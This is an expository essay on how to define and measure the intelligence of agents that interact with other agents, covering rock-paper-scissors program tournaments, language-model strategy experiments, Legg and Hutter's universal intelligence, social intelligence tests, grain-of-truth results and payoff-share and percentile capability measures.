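# Defining intelligence for agents that act among other agents

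## What it means to measure an agent among other agents

Game theory studies situations in which several decision-makers affect one another's results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* (2006) adds that no player may have intended the outcome. An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Attempts to define an agent's intelligence have mostly started with one agent on its own. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some seventy definitions and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition works well enough when the environment is a maze or a puzzle, but researchers disagree about what to measure when the environment contains other agents with their own goals.

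The difficulty already appears in rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Suppose three players meet in long matches, scoring 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. One always plays rock. Another, the mixer, picks each move at random with equal probability. The third, the pattern-spotter, uses its opponent's past moves to predict the next one and plays whatever beats it.

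The pattern-spotter beats the rock player in nearly every round. The mixer only breaks even against the rock player on average, since it wins, loses and ties a third of the rounds each. But no opponent can do better than break even against the mixer on average, while the pattern-spotter can be exploited. If its rule is to beat the opponent's most frequent move so far, an opponent who knows the rule can open with a few rocks, so that the pattern-spotter starts playing paper. The opponent then switches to scissors and keeps winning until scissors becomes its most frequent move. When the pattern-spotter switches to rock, the opponent switches to paper.

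Programs of all three types exist. For *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues collected 43 of them, most from a programming competition in the early 2000s, and had every pair play matches of 1,000 rounds. Five of the programs, including three increasingly sophisticated pattern-spotters, scored as follows.

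| Program | How it plays | Average score per match | Heaviest average loss to any one program |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockBot | Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |
| RandBot | Each move with equal probability | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| FreqBot2 | Beats the opponent's most frequent move | −342 | 999 |
| RussRocker4 | Predicts the next move from the moves just before it | 172 | 530 |
| Greenberg | Runs many predictors and follows whichever has done best | 288 | 3.6 |

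Which agent is the most intelligent depends on the measure. By average score, Greenberg ranks first and RussRocker4 is far ahead of RandBot. By heaviest loss, RandBot ranks first and RussRocker4 looks fragile. RandBot's heaviest loss of 1.2 is presumably noise, since its expected loss to any opponent is zero. If detecting patterns is itself the mark of intelligence, then even FreqBot2 is more intelligent than RandBot, which detects none, although FreqBot2 finishes below it on both measures.

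Lanctot and colleagues argue that neither the average score nor the heaviest loss is enough alone, and they subtract the heaviest loss from the average score. On this combined measure, Greenberg leads all 43 programs, and RandBot, at about −1, moves ahead of RussRocker4, at −357. They acknowledge that weighting the two equally is an assumption. The average score also depends on which opponents are in the population. If a fraction *a* of the opponents always play rock, a fraction *b* can trap the pattern-spotter, and the rest mix, then the pattern-spotter earns roughly *a* − *b* per round and the mixer earns 0. Either can therefore score higher, depending on the population, without changing how it plays.

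Definitions fall into two families. Utility-based definitions measure an agent by the payoff it obtains. Strategy-based definitions measure an agent by the strategies it can play, predict or imitate, or by the quality of the strategy it plays.

Experiments with language models have tested the pattern-spotter's skill and the mixer's skill separately. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 411 people in 300-round matches against 15 simple programs. The frontier models won more often than the people, apparently because they kept a more elaborate model of the opponent. All 15 programs had a pattern to find, so the experiment rewarded the pattern-spotter's skill. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested the mixer's skill by having six language models choose between two letters with stated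 probabilities. None did so reliably without a random-number tool. They came much closer with the tool, but most could still be exploited in a game where they had to choose the probabilities themselves. The two studies used different models, so they do not show that any one system has one skill and lacks the other.

### The concepts of game theory in one game

A payoff, which economists also call utility, is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for an agent. It need not be monetary or selfish. According to the textbook chapter *Representations of Games*, it can include fairness and altruism.

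A strategy is a complete rule for what an agent does in every situation of a game. The same chapter illustrates this with two people, Andy and Barb, and two identical items. Andy proposes to keep both items, share them, or give both away. Barb then accepts or refuses, and if she refuses, neither person gets anything. Andy has three strategies, while Barb has 2³ = 8, because her strategy must include an answer to each proposal, even those Andy never makes. If she refuses only when Andy proposes to keep both items, he gets 0 by making that proposal and 1 by proposing to share.

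In a single round of rock-paper-scissors each player has three pure strategies, one per move. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to them. Let the opponent play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. The expected payoffs are then:

- rock: *s* − *p*
- paper: *r* − *s*
- scissors: *p* − *r*

A best response is a strategy that earns the highest possible payoff against the other players' given strategies. Against the rock player (*r* = 1), rock, paper and scissors earn 0, 1 and −1, so paper is the only best response. The three payoffs always add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive. They are all zero only when *r* = *p* = *s* = 1/3, so any uneven mix loses to some move. Against the even mix, every strategy is a best response, including always playing rock.

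A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. This game has exactly one, in which both players mix equally. If one player's mix were uneven, the other player's best response would earn more than zero, so the uneven player would earn less than zero. But that player could have secured zero by mixing equally, so the uneven mix was not a best response. *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a paper on making language models choose at random, treats equal mixing as a defence because the expected payoff stays the same whatever the opponent does. This also means that equal mixing gains nothing from an opponent who plays badly.

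Rock-paper-scissors with these payoffs is a zero-sum game, one in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, both can gain or both can lose. A small change in the payoffs can turn the first kind into the second. In the matches that Wang and colleagues studied, a win scored 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Equal mixing is still the equilibrium of a single round and gives each player an average of 2/3 of a point, but two players who took turns winning would average a full point each. A low score in such a game may therefore reflect a failure to cooperate as much as a failure to outwit the opponent. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014) point out in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* that with three or more players, cooperation can matter even in a zero-sum game, because two players can ally against a third.

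The last concept is the mechanism, a set of rules, such as an auction, that turns participants' actions into an outcome. Someone designs these rules with the participants' self-interest in mind. Barb's right to refuse is a rule of this kind. Without it, a selfish Andy keeps both items. A designer who gives Barb this right in the hope of an even split is relying on Andy to foresee what she will do.

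### Why a measure for one agent does not carry over

Unlike a maze, an opponent may change in response to the agent being tested. The rock player might notice a long run of losses and change moves, which would make the pattern-spotter's next hundred rounds a different task from the last hundred. Even when opponents do not adapt, their ability affects how hard the task is. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) describe this as a circular problem, because the tester must already know how intelligent the other agents are to know how difficult the test is.

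They also tried the transfer experimentally, starting from an existing single-agent test in which an agent moves among nine cells and collects the positive and negative rewards that two scripted figures leave behind. They evaluated six agents: an "oracle" that knew where the next positive reward would appear, a simple follower that chased the source of positive rewards, a random mover, and three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn from the rewards they receive. When each agent was tested alone, the follower averaged slightly above 0.5, the random mover averaged 0, and the three learners approached the follower's average after 10,000 steps. When all six agents competed for the same rewards in the same space, the learners did no better than the random mover.

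Part of that fall occurred because the agents now shared a limited supply of rewards, but strong competitors were not the main cause. When the researchers removed the oracle and the follower, the learners still scored below 0.02. Two of the learners got close to 0.2 only after the researchers also removed the random mover and allowed 100,000 steps. Their explanation is that each extra agent, even one that moves at random, multiplies the number of situations a learner has to tell apart. These learners were simple algorithms that store a separate value for every situation, and methods that generalize between situations might do better. The scale itself, however, stops working as calibrated whichever learners are tested. The single-agent test was calibrated so that random behaviour scored 0, but among other agents the random mover scored below 0 because the others had taken most of the positive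 rewards.

The rock-paper-scissors experiments show that an algorithm's score also depends on the opponents it meets in training and testing. Lanctot and colleagues trained one learning algorithm in several ways. Against the 43 programs, it averaged about 16 points per match after practicing with a copy of itself, and 220 after practicing with the programs themselves. When the researchers held back ten programs during training and tested it on those alone, it earned 120 to 130. None of these results alone is the algorithm's score. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call social intelligence a relative property, with no definite value until one specifies the other agents and the range of environments. In their example, lions are good at predicting zebras but may be worse with other prey.

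### What a good measure should do

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo list several practical properties that a good test should have, including reliability, bounded scores, symmetry between roles and the ability to distinguish between agents. Three other requirements matter more for choosing among definitions.

A measure should not depend on the scale of the payoffs. If a win at rock-paper-scissors were worth ten points and a loss minus ten, Greenberg's average would rise from 288 to 2,880 even if it played the same way, and in a total over several games, the game with the largest payoffs would determine the ranking. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) state this requirement precisely in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. Two payoff functions *u* and *u′* represent the same preferences if and only if *u′* = *au* + *b* for some constants *a* > 0 and *b*. A measure of an individual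 agent's capability should give the same value for both functions.

Changing one prize alone, unlike scaling them all, changes the game. Foster used a game in which a Row player chooses Top or Bottom and a Column player chooses Left or Right. Row earns *k* at Top-Left, 2 at Bottom-Right and 1 otherwise. Column earns 2 where Row earns 1, and 1 elsewhere. A base prize multiplies all these payoffs. If *q* is the probability of Left, Row is indifferent between Top and Bottom when *kq* + (1 − *q*) = *q* + 2(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 1/*k*. So a higher *k* changes Column's equilibrium strategy, while Row should still play Top half the time. Multiplying the base prize by ten moved no model's average choices by more than 4.4 percentage points. When *k* was raised to 8, all six models chose Top as Row in at least 95 percent of replies, much as human subjects had done in an earlier experiment.

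Whether this counts against the models again depends on the definition of intelligence. Their play is far from equilibrium, but one of the six, GPT-6 Luna, chose Left in 23 percent of its replies as Column, compared with 12.5 percent in equilibrium. Top is the best response to an opponent that plays this way.

A measure should also separate an agent's goals from how well it pursues them. An automated car that takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the beachfront may have a different objective from the passenger, or it may share the passenger's objective but choose routes badly. Sourbut and colleagues call the first a problem of alignment and the second a problem of capability, and they require that any degree of alignment can occur with any degree of capability. The player who always plays rock raises the same question, because they may be losing on purpose so that a small child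 can win.

The third requirement is that one can compute the measure from observed play. This is difficult because move counts can hide a predictable pattern. One of the 43 programs, PiBot, takes its moves from the digits of pi. A tally of its moves would look much like RandBot's, yet an opponent that knew the sequence would win every round. Foster found a clearer case with *k* = 2, where the model Gemma 4, playing as Row, chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster had balanced the order of the actions, the pooled share was one half, the equilibrium value, even though the model did no mixing. Asking an agent for its strategy doesn't solve the problem, because the language models in *Failure to Mix* (2025) worked out a correct mixed strategy in their reasoning and then did not carry it out.

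Sourbut and colleagues identify a more general obstacle. Judging how well an agent did requires comparing its result with better and worse ones it could have had, but an agent of fixed ability may never be observed producing them. Observing an agent in a group also doesn't show how it would do alone. The researchers can estimate upper bounds on capability if they assume that payoffs are never negative and that they can observe the agents both alone and together. Even then, their capability estimates were much less accurate than their alignment estimates.

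That assumes the observer sees the payoffs as well as the moves. If the observer sees only the moves, the requirement to compute the measure from play conflicts with the requirement to separate what a player wants from its ability. A player who chooses rock in a thousand rounds of rock-paper-scissors could be an incompetent player who wants to win or a competent one who wants to lose, and another thousand rounds of rock against the same opponent would not show which.

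## Intelligence as payoff earned across many games and opponents

One way around this conflict is to fix the goal in advance. The tester attaches payoffs to outcomes, reports them to the agent during play, and assumes that the agent wants to earn as much as it can. A player who loses a thousand rounds on purpose then scores the same as one who cannot do any better, but the tester can compare a person, an animal and a program on the same scale without knowing how any of them works inside.

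### The case for averaging

Payoff in a single game would be a poor measure of intelligence. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves that for any agent and any environment without chance, a second agent can earn exactly the same payoff by reciting a fixed list of the first agent's moves, whatever it observes. The recital generally fails once the environment changes, so a tester who uses many environments can tell the two agents apart.

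Averaging also reduces the role of luck. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) describes a game in which a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins the note. After twelve rounds, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. That player would do better in this game, but over many games the player who acts on the evidence should earn more.

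One could instead measure a skill that leads to payoffs, such as prediction. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions, including IQ scores, reward optimization and predictive ability, using the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's four criteria of similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. Chen favours prediction but adds a second component, the ability to benefit from predictions, because prediction alone doesn't explain how those benefits arise. Some such addition is necessary because a rock-paper-scissors player who foresaw every move but always played rock would predict perfectly and still get the same score as RockBot. Average payoff avoids this problem, since prediction raises it only when the agent uses what it predicts.

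### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, described by the probability of each action after any history of observations, payoffs and earlier actions.
- *μ* is an environment, described by the probability of each observation and payoff after any such history.
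- *E* is the set of environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate and whose payoffs never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total payoff that the agent can expect in the environment, which lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the reference machine.

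The result Υ(*π*) is the agent's universal intelligence. The cap on total payoff keeps the sum finite and lets each environment's own payoffs determine how much early success counts. Without it, the definition would need a rule for comparing an agent that quickly settles for 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds and then earns 1 per round.

The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description, so an environment that takes ten more bits gets 1/1,024 of the weight. The weights have to be unequal because, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out, nobody can weight infinitely many environments equally. Simpler environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴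 − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits and gives 58. An agent that prefers simple explanations will on average do well under these weights. A complex environment can still be easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

*Universal Intelligence* works out how some agents would rank. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all others. An agent that only keeps a table of which action gave the best payoff after each observation ranks above both Deep Blue and an agent that moves at random. The table learner fails in a very simple environment that gives a payoff only when the agent changes its action from one step to the next, because it doesn't remember its own last action. A version with a longer memory succeeds and ranks higher. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that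 considers every environment in *E*, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with the history so far, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

Nobody can compute the measure exactly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces this to the halting problem. A tester can find a short program that describes an environment, but establishing *K*(*μ*) would require ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can determine whether a running program will ever stop. Legg and Hutter compare this to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which nobody can fully test for either, and conclude that researchers should keep the definition and look for better tests. They suggest generating environment programs at random and testing agents on the sample. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* suggests replacing *K* with Levin's complexity, which also takes a program's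 running time into account and is computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) develops a practical version because the original is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

### Adding other agents

For this formula, an opponent that follows a fixed program is part of the environment. Chess against one program is one environment, and chess against another program is a second. But a program that plays well is usually long. If a capable opponent takes 200 bits more to describe than an empty maze does, a game against it gets 2^(−200) of the maze's weight. According to Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, it is virtually impossible to generate an environment with social behaviour at random from the formal definition. They therefore separate the other agents from the environment and give them weights of their own:

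Υ(*π*) = Σ *w*(*μ*) × *w*(*i*) × *w*(*l*) × *R*(*π*; *μ*, *i*, *l*)

The sum runs over environments *μ*, positions *i* and line-ups *l*. A position is a role in the game, such as White or Black in chess. A line-up is a list of the agents, or companions, that fill the other positions. *R* is the evaluated agent's expected average payoff per step in that position with those companions, and the tester chooses each weight *w*. In the simplest version, each possible companion has a single weight, and a line-up's weight is the product of its members' weights. For example, two companions with weights 0.5 and 0.2 form a line-up with weight 0.1.

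Some of the other agents may be teammates, which in this framework always receive the same payoff as the evaluated agent. Capable teammates raise the agent's score, and capable opponents lower it. Generosity or openness raises the score only if it improves the agent's payoff. The sum may also include environments in which the other agents make no difference. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore call their formula a skeleton and use a list of properties to decide which environments belong in a test of social intelligence.

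Agents in the same test do not necessarily interact. They describe two agents that each search for the way out of a separate maze. The tester could give both agents the average of their results, or subtract one result from the other to make the game zero-sum. The payoffs would then depend on both agents, yet neither agent could influence or even notice the other. Their first property, action dependency, excludes such cases. It is the average difference between the evaluated agent's action sequences across every pair of different line-ups. Another property, reward dependency, is whether the other agents affect the agent's payoffs. A third, anticipation, is whether the agent benefits from foreseeing what opponents or teammates will do.

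Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo apply the properties to matching pennies, the prisoner's dilemma, a predator-prey chase, Pac-Man and the robot soccer game RoboCup. The degree of social interaction in a game, like social intelligence itself, depends on who plays. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose one possible opponent always shows heads and the other always shows tails. An evaluated player who always shows heads acts identically against both, so action dependency is zero, even though the player wins every round against one opponent and loses every round against the other. A player who copies the opponent's last move acts differently against each, so action dependency is high for that player.

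Richer environments allow more interaction, but their results are harder to interpret. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo complain that multi-agent testbeds such as robot soccer mix social ability with many other skills, and that it is hard to tell how much of a result comes from competing and how much from cooperating. They also note that unequal roles, such as predator and prey, make an agent's ability harder to assess because its performance depends on its role. But if a game is so simple that its equilibrium is easy to find, it may not distinguish good players from mediocre ones.

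### Who chooses the weights

The ranking in rock-paper-scissors depended on the mix of opponents, and the same happens in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. In a common version, both earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player 0. Suppose a tester compares a player who always defects with one who plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. Matches last ten rounds. Half of the possible opponents, at first, always cooperate, and the rest play tit-for-tat. The average payoffs per round are:

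| Evaluated player | Against an opponent who always cooperates | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 5 | 1.4 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 |

The 1.4 is the average of 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. If the unconditional cooperators have weight *w*, the defector's score is 5*w* + 1.4(1 − *w*) = 1.4 + 3.6*w*, while tit-for-tat's score is always 3. The defector therefore ranks first whenever *w* is above 4/9. With equal weights, the defector leads by 3.2 to 3. If the cooperators' weight drops to 0.3, the defector's score falls to 2.48 and tit-for-tat ranks first.

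Weighting opponents by simplicity still leaves a choice, because program length depends on the reference machine. If unconditional cooperation takes one bit less to describe than tit-for-tat, *w* is 2/3 and the defector leads 3.8 to 3. On a machine where tit-for-tat is one bit shorter, *w* is 1/3 and the defector trails 2.6 to 3. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking can change in this way. In partial defence, they note that switching machines lengthens descriptions by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the machines. But a 100-bit translation program can still change a weight by a factor of up to 2^100. They propose using only simple reference machines and expect highly capable agents to be little affected, but admit that no elegant solution exists. Even AIXI's first place depends on the reference machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*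 (2014) notes that AIXI has the maximum score if it uses the same machine as the measure.

*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) raises the related complaint that these weights heavily favour the simplest problems. Alexander observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance on the rest almost completely determines the score. This is a serious drawback in a measure of skill against other agents, since the simplest opponents are ones like RockBot.

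Another reply is to weight opponents by their own success. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe an earlier proposal that starts from some distribution of agents and repeatedly raises the probability of those that perform well, much as evolution does. For example, a population might start with equal numbers of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat players, with each type's weight multiplied by its average payoff after every generation. At first, defectors earn an average of 2.47 and tit-for-tat players 2.30, because the defectors exploit the cooperators. This advantage shrinks as cooperators become rarer. After three reweightings, tit-for-tat leads by 2.15 to 2.06, and it stays ahead from then on.

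This result makes the procedure look attractive because the final opponents are harder to exploit than the initial ones, but it depends on the starting population. If there are no unconditional cooperators and fewer than one player in 17 uses tit-for-tat, the defectors earn more from the beginning and take over. A type can also gain weight without being hard to beat, because the procedure rewards success against whichever types are common. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo add that it is not easy to derive a definition of social intelligence, or a way of building test environments, from this procedure.

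Alexander drops numerical weights and treats environments as voters. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more in it, or for a tie, regardless of the size of the difference. Multiplying all the payoffs in one environment by 10,000 therefore doesn't change its vote, so the method meets the requirement about payoff scales. For chess, the voters could be an endless list of chess programs, each casting one vote based on a game it plays as White and another based on a game it plays as Black.

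Combining the environments' votes is difficult because majority rule can go in circles. If three environments rank the agents A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that with finitely many voters and at least three candidates, one voter must dictate the outcome under any rule that respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of candidates using only how voters rank those two. With infinitely many voters, other rules exist. Each corresponds to an ultrafilter, which determines which sets of voters count as winning blocs. The empty set never wins, adding voters to a winning bloc leaves it winning, exactly one of any set and its complement wins, and the voters common to two winning blocs also form a winning bloc.

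The condition on common voters prevents circular rankings. If A beats B in one winning bloc of environments and B beats C in another, then A beats C in every environment the two blocs share, and those environments also form a winning bloc.

Mathematicians have proved that ultrafilters without a dictator exist, but also that nobody can exhibit a specific one, so Alexander's method cannot produce an actual ranking. Under such an ultrafilter, no finite set of environments is a winning bloc, so an agent's results against the first million chess programs on the list would not affect its rank. The choice of ultrafilter also determines which opponents matter. Suppose the even-numbered environments are ten-round matches against unconditional cooperators and the odd-numbered ones are matches against tit-for-tat. Exactly one of these sets is a winning bloc. If it is the even-numbered set, the defector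 ranks above tit-for-tat, and otherwise it ranks below. Alexander accepts this dependence and suggests that different electorates may measure different kinds of intelligence.

### An ideal agent among its equals

Even with agreed weights, AIXI, the agent at the top of the scale, fails to consider games against a second AIXI. It considers only environments that a program can compute, and AIXI itself is not computable. More generally, an agent that predicts others by considering a class of strategies often ends up playing a strategy outside that class.

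*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the problem with an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player assumes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until it meets a defection, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about that round is a strategy of the same kind, so two such players can predict each other. If they also consider tit-for-tat possible, the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider. Their beliefs then lack a grain of truth, meaning some positive probability for the strategy the other player actually uses. A grain of truth matters because Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that if every player in an infinitely repeated game has one and best-responds to its beliefs, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

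Leike and colleagues' solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" The program may itself consult the oracle, so it could check whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then do the opposite, contradicting the oracle. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

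The proof then has two steps. The first shows that the agent's predictions belong to the class. A Bayesian agent, which starts with probabilities for all the possibilities and updates them on what it sees, predicts by averaging over all programs that can consult the oracle, and such a program can calculate this average too. The second step shows the same for the agent's choice between two actions, whose expected payoffs *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1. The agent asks the oracle whether a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + *a* − *b*)/2 does so more than half the time, which is true exactly when the first action is better. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may give either answer, and the agent loses nothing. The best response is therefore in the class, and agents of equal power can assign positive probability to one another's strategies. No program can compute a reflective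 oracle exactly, but a program can approximate at least one of them ever more closely, though it can't calculate how close it has come.

A grain of truth is still not enough when the agents don't know which game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies in which one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always shows heads. The first player, who wins when the coins match, wins two-thirds of the rounds. The second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads, but it is almost certain that any departure from heads would bring zero payoff forever, so it never tries. Each player still maximizes its average payoff under its own initial probabilities, so an agent can be ideal by that standard and keep losing to an obvious pattern.

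Agents that explore avoid this trap. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of a best response approaches 1, even in an unknown game. The result is theoretical and does not include an estimate of how long this takes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies the same methods to agents that also predict their own behaviour, and constructs one with consistent beliefs about its own strategy.

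Self-prediction is central to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025). Unlike AIXI, which treats its own choices as separate from the world it predicts, the paper's embedded agents consider themselves part of that world and predict their own actions along with everything else. They can therefore be uncertain about what kind of program they are, and an agent's own choice becomes evidence about what similar agents will do. The paper shows that idealized agents of this kind can form consistent predictions of each other, including unlimited levels of predictions about predictions, and can cooperate in ways that classical agents cannot.

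A single round of the prisoner's dilemma illustrates how this could happen. A classical agent takes the other player's move as given, so it defects, which earns more whatever that move is. An embedded agent might instead believe that the other player will make the same choice as itself with probability *q*, whichever choice that is. It then expects 3*q* from cooperating and 5(1 − *q*) + *q* = 5 − 4*q* from defecting, so it cooperates if *q* is above 5/7. Two agents that cooperate for this reason earn 3 each, while two classical agents earn 1 each, although neither cooperator is playing a best response to the other's move. In this example the embedded agent's advantage comes entirely from opponents that resemble it, so its rank by average payoff would depend on how much weight the tester gives to such opponents.

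## Capability as a share of the attainable payoff

An agent's average payoff also depends on the payoffs available in the games. Earning 9 is excellent if the most it could have earned was 10, but poor if it could have earned 100. Two definitions correct for this by comparing the agent's payoff with what it could have earned if the other players had acted as they did. Sourbut and colleagues measure where the agent's payoff falls within the range of attainable payoffs. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, measure the fraction of the agent's alternatives that would have earned no more.

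### Position within the range of payoffs

Sourbut and colleagues first consider counting the strategies available to an agent. They reject this because having fewer strategies can help. People rule out options in advance to save computation, to avoid a temptation or to make an opponent back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can only go straight, so the other driver's best choice is to swerve. Sourbut and colleagues also avoid measuring an agent's time and memory, because they want a definition that applies however much of each it has.

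They take from Legg and Hutter the idea that capability is success at achieving one's goals, whatever the goals are, and translate it into closeness to a best response. Fix the other players' strategies, and let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest expected payoffs the agent could then get. A strategy is an *ε*-best response if its expected payoff *u* satisfies

*u* ≥ *m* + (1 − *ε*)(*M* − *m*)

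Only best responses qualify when *ε* = 0, and every strategy qualifies when *ε* = 1. The agent's individual capability is 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is the smallest value for which its strategy qualifies. When *M* and *m* differ, this equals (*u* − *m*)/(*M* − *m*), the agent's share of the attainable range. Adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by a positive number, does not change the share.

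In Sourbut and colleagues' driving example, two automated cars each choose between the motorway and the beachfront. A car that has the road to itself gets a payoff of 6 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff to 3 on the motorway or 0 on the beachfront. The motorway is therefore better whatever the other car does, by 3 to 2 if the other car takes the motorway and by 6 to 0 if it takes the beachfront. Suppose a car miscalculates one time in ten and takes the beachfront. Its capability is 0.9 whichever road the other car takes, but its mistakes reduce its average payoff by 0.1 when the other car takes the motorway and by 0.6 when it takes the beachfront. Capability shows how well the car did relative to the difference between its best and worst attainable payoffs, but not how large that difference was.

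The definition also does not specify why an agent falls short. Other models of limited rationality assume a particular pattern of errors, such as a fixed chance of moving at random. Sourbut and colleagues compare their definition to satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for choosing a good enough option.

This definition meets Sourbut and colleagues' requirement that any degree of capability can occur with any degree of alignment. Alignment compares the agent's payoff function with that of the person it acts for, while capability describes how the agent plays. In the driving example, the payoffs alone determine the cars' alignment with their passengers (1/3 and 5/6 on a scale from 0 to 1), but not the cars' capabilities. Sourbut and colleagues decided against measuring alignment only over equilibrium outcomes because those outcomes depend on how capable the agents are.

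The score therefore always uses the agent's own payoffs. When the other car takes the motorway, the first passenger gets 2 from the motorway and 4 from the beachfront. If that passenger's car takes the motorway nine times in ten, it has a capability of 0.9 by its own payoffs but would score 0.1 by the passenger's.

### The fraction of alternatives that do no better

Wolpert and Tumer studied systems of many learning agents, in which a designer gives each agent its own payoff function to improve the system as a whole. They needed to measure how well each agent pursued its payoffs without knowing how it worked inside. Some game theorists had modelled players as simple machines and measured their capacity by the number of internal states. Wolpert and Tumer objected that the results would depend heavily on the choice of model, and that such models leave out important features of real learners.

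They rejected raw payoff as well. It changes when someone rewrites the payoffs on another scale, even if every outcome keeps its rank, and it penalizes an agent for missing a payoff that the other players had put out of reach. They therefore compared the agent's move with its alternatives while holding the others' moves fixed. In a game with finitely many moves, their measure, which they call intelligence, is

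*N*(*x*) = Σ *w*(*x′*) × [*u*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x′*, *y*)], summed over the agent's possible moves *x′*

- *x* is the agent's actual move, and *y* stands for the moves of everyone else.
- *w*(*x′*) is the weight of each possible move, and the weights add up to 1.
- The square bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not.

With equal weights, this is the fraction of moves that would have done no better, counting ties and the actual move. It works like a percentile and is called that below. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, describe it as a way to "standardize" utility functions, because the result reflects only how a move ranks against the others. Wolpert and Tumer state that any conversion of payoffs with this property and a few other simple ones must take the same form. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the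 Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, call an agent with a score of 1 "fully rational", since no other move would have earned it more. If every agent scores 1, they are in a Nash equilibrium.

The percentile does not separate skill from luck, and it can be calculated for any goal the observer proposes. Suppose a player chooses rock against an opponent who chooses paper. If the goal is to win, rock scores 1/3, because the other two moves would have done better. If the goal is to lose, rock scores 1. Wolpert and Tumer point out that an incompetent agent may, by luck, score higher for some other goal than for the one it is pursuing. A high score for losing is therefore only weak evidence that the player wants to lose.

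### One payoff, two scores

Suppose an agent can choose between four options that pay 0, 1, 9 and 10, and it takes the 9. Its share of the attainable payoff is 0.9. Its percentile is 0.75, because three of the four options, including its own, pay no more than 9. The table shows how both scores change when the payoffs change and the agent keeps the same option.

| Change | Available payoffs | Share | Percentile |
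|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 9, 10 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Every payoff squared | 0, 1, 81, 100 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Worthless option duplicated | 0, 0, 1, 9, 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Best option duplicated | 0, 1, 9, 10, 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
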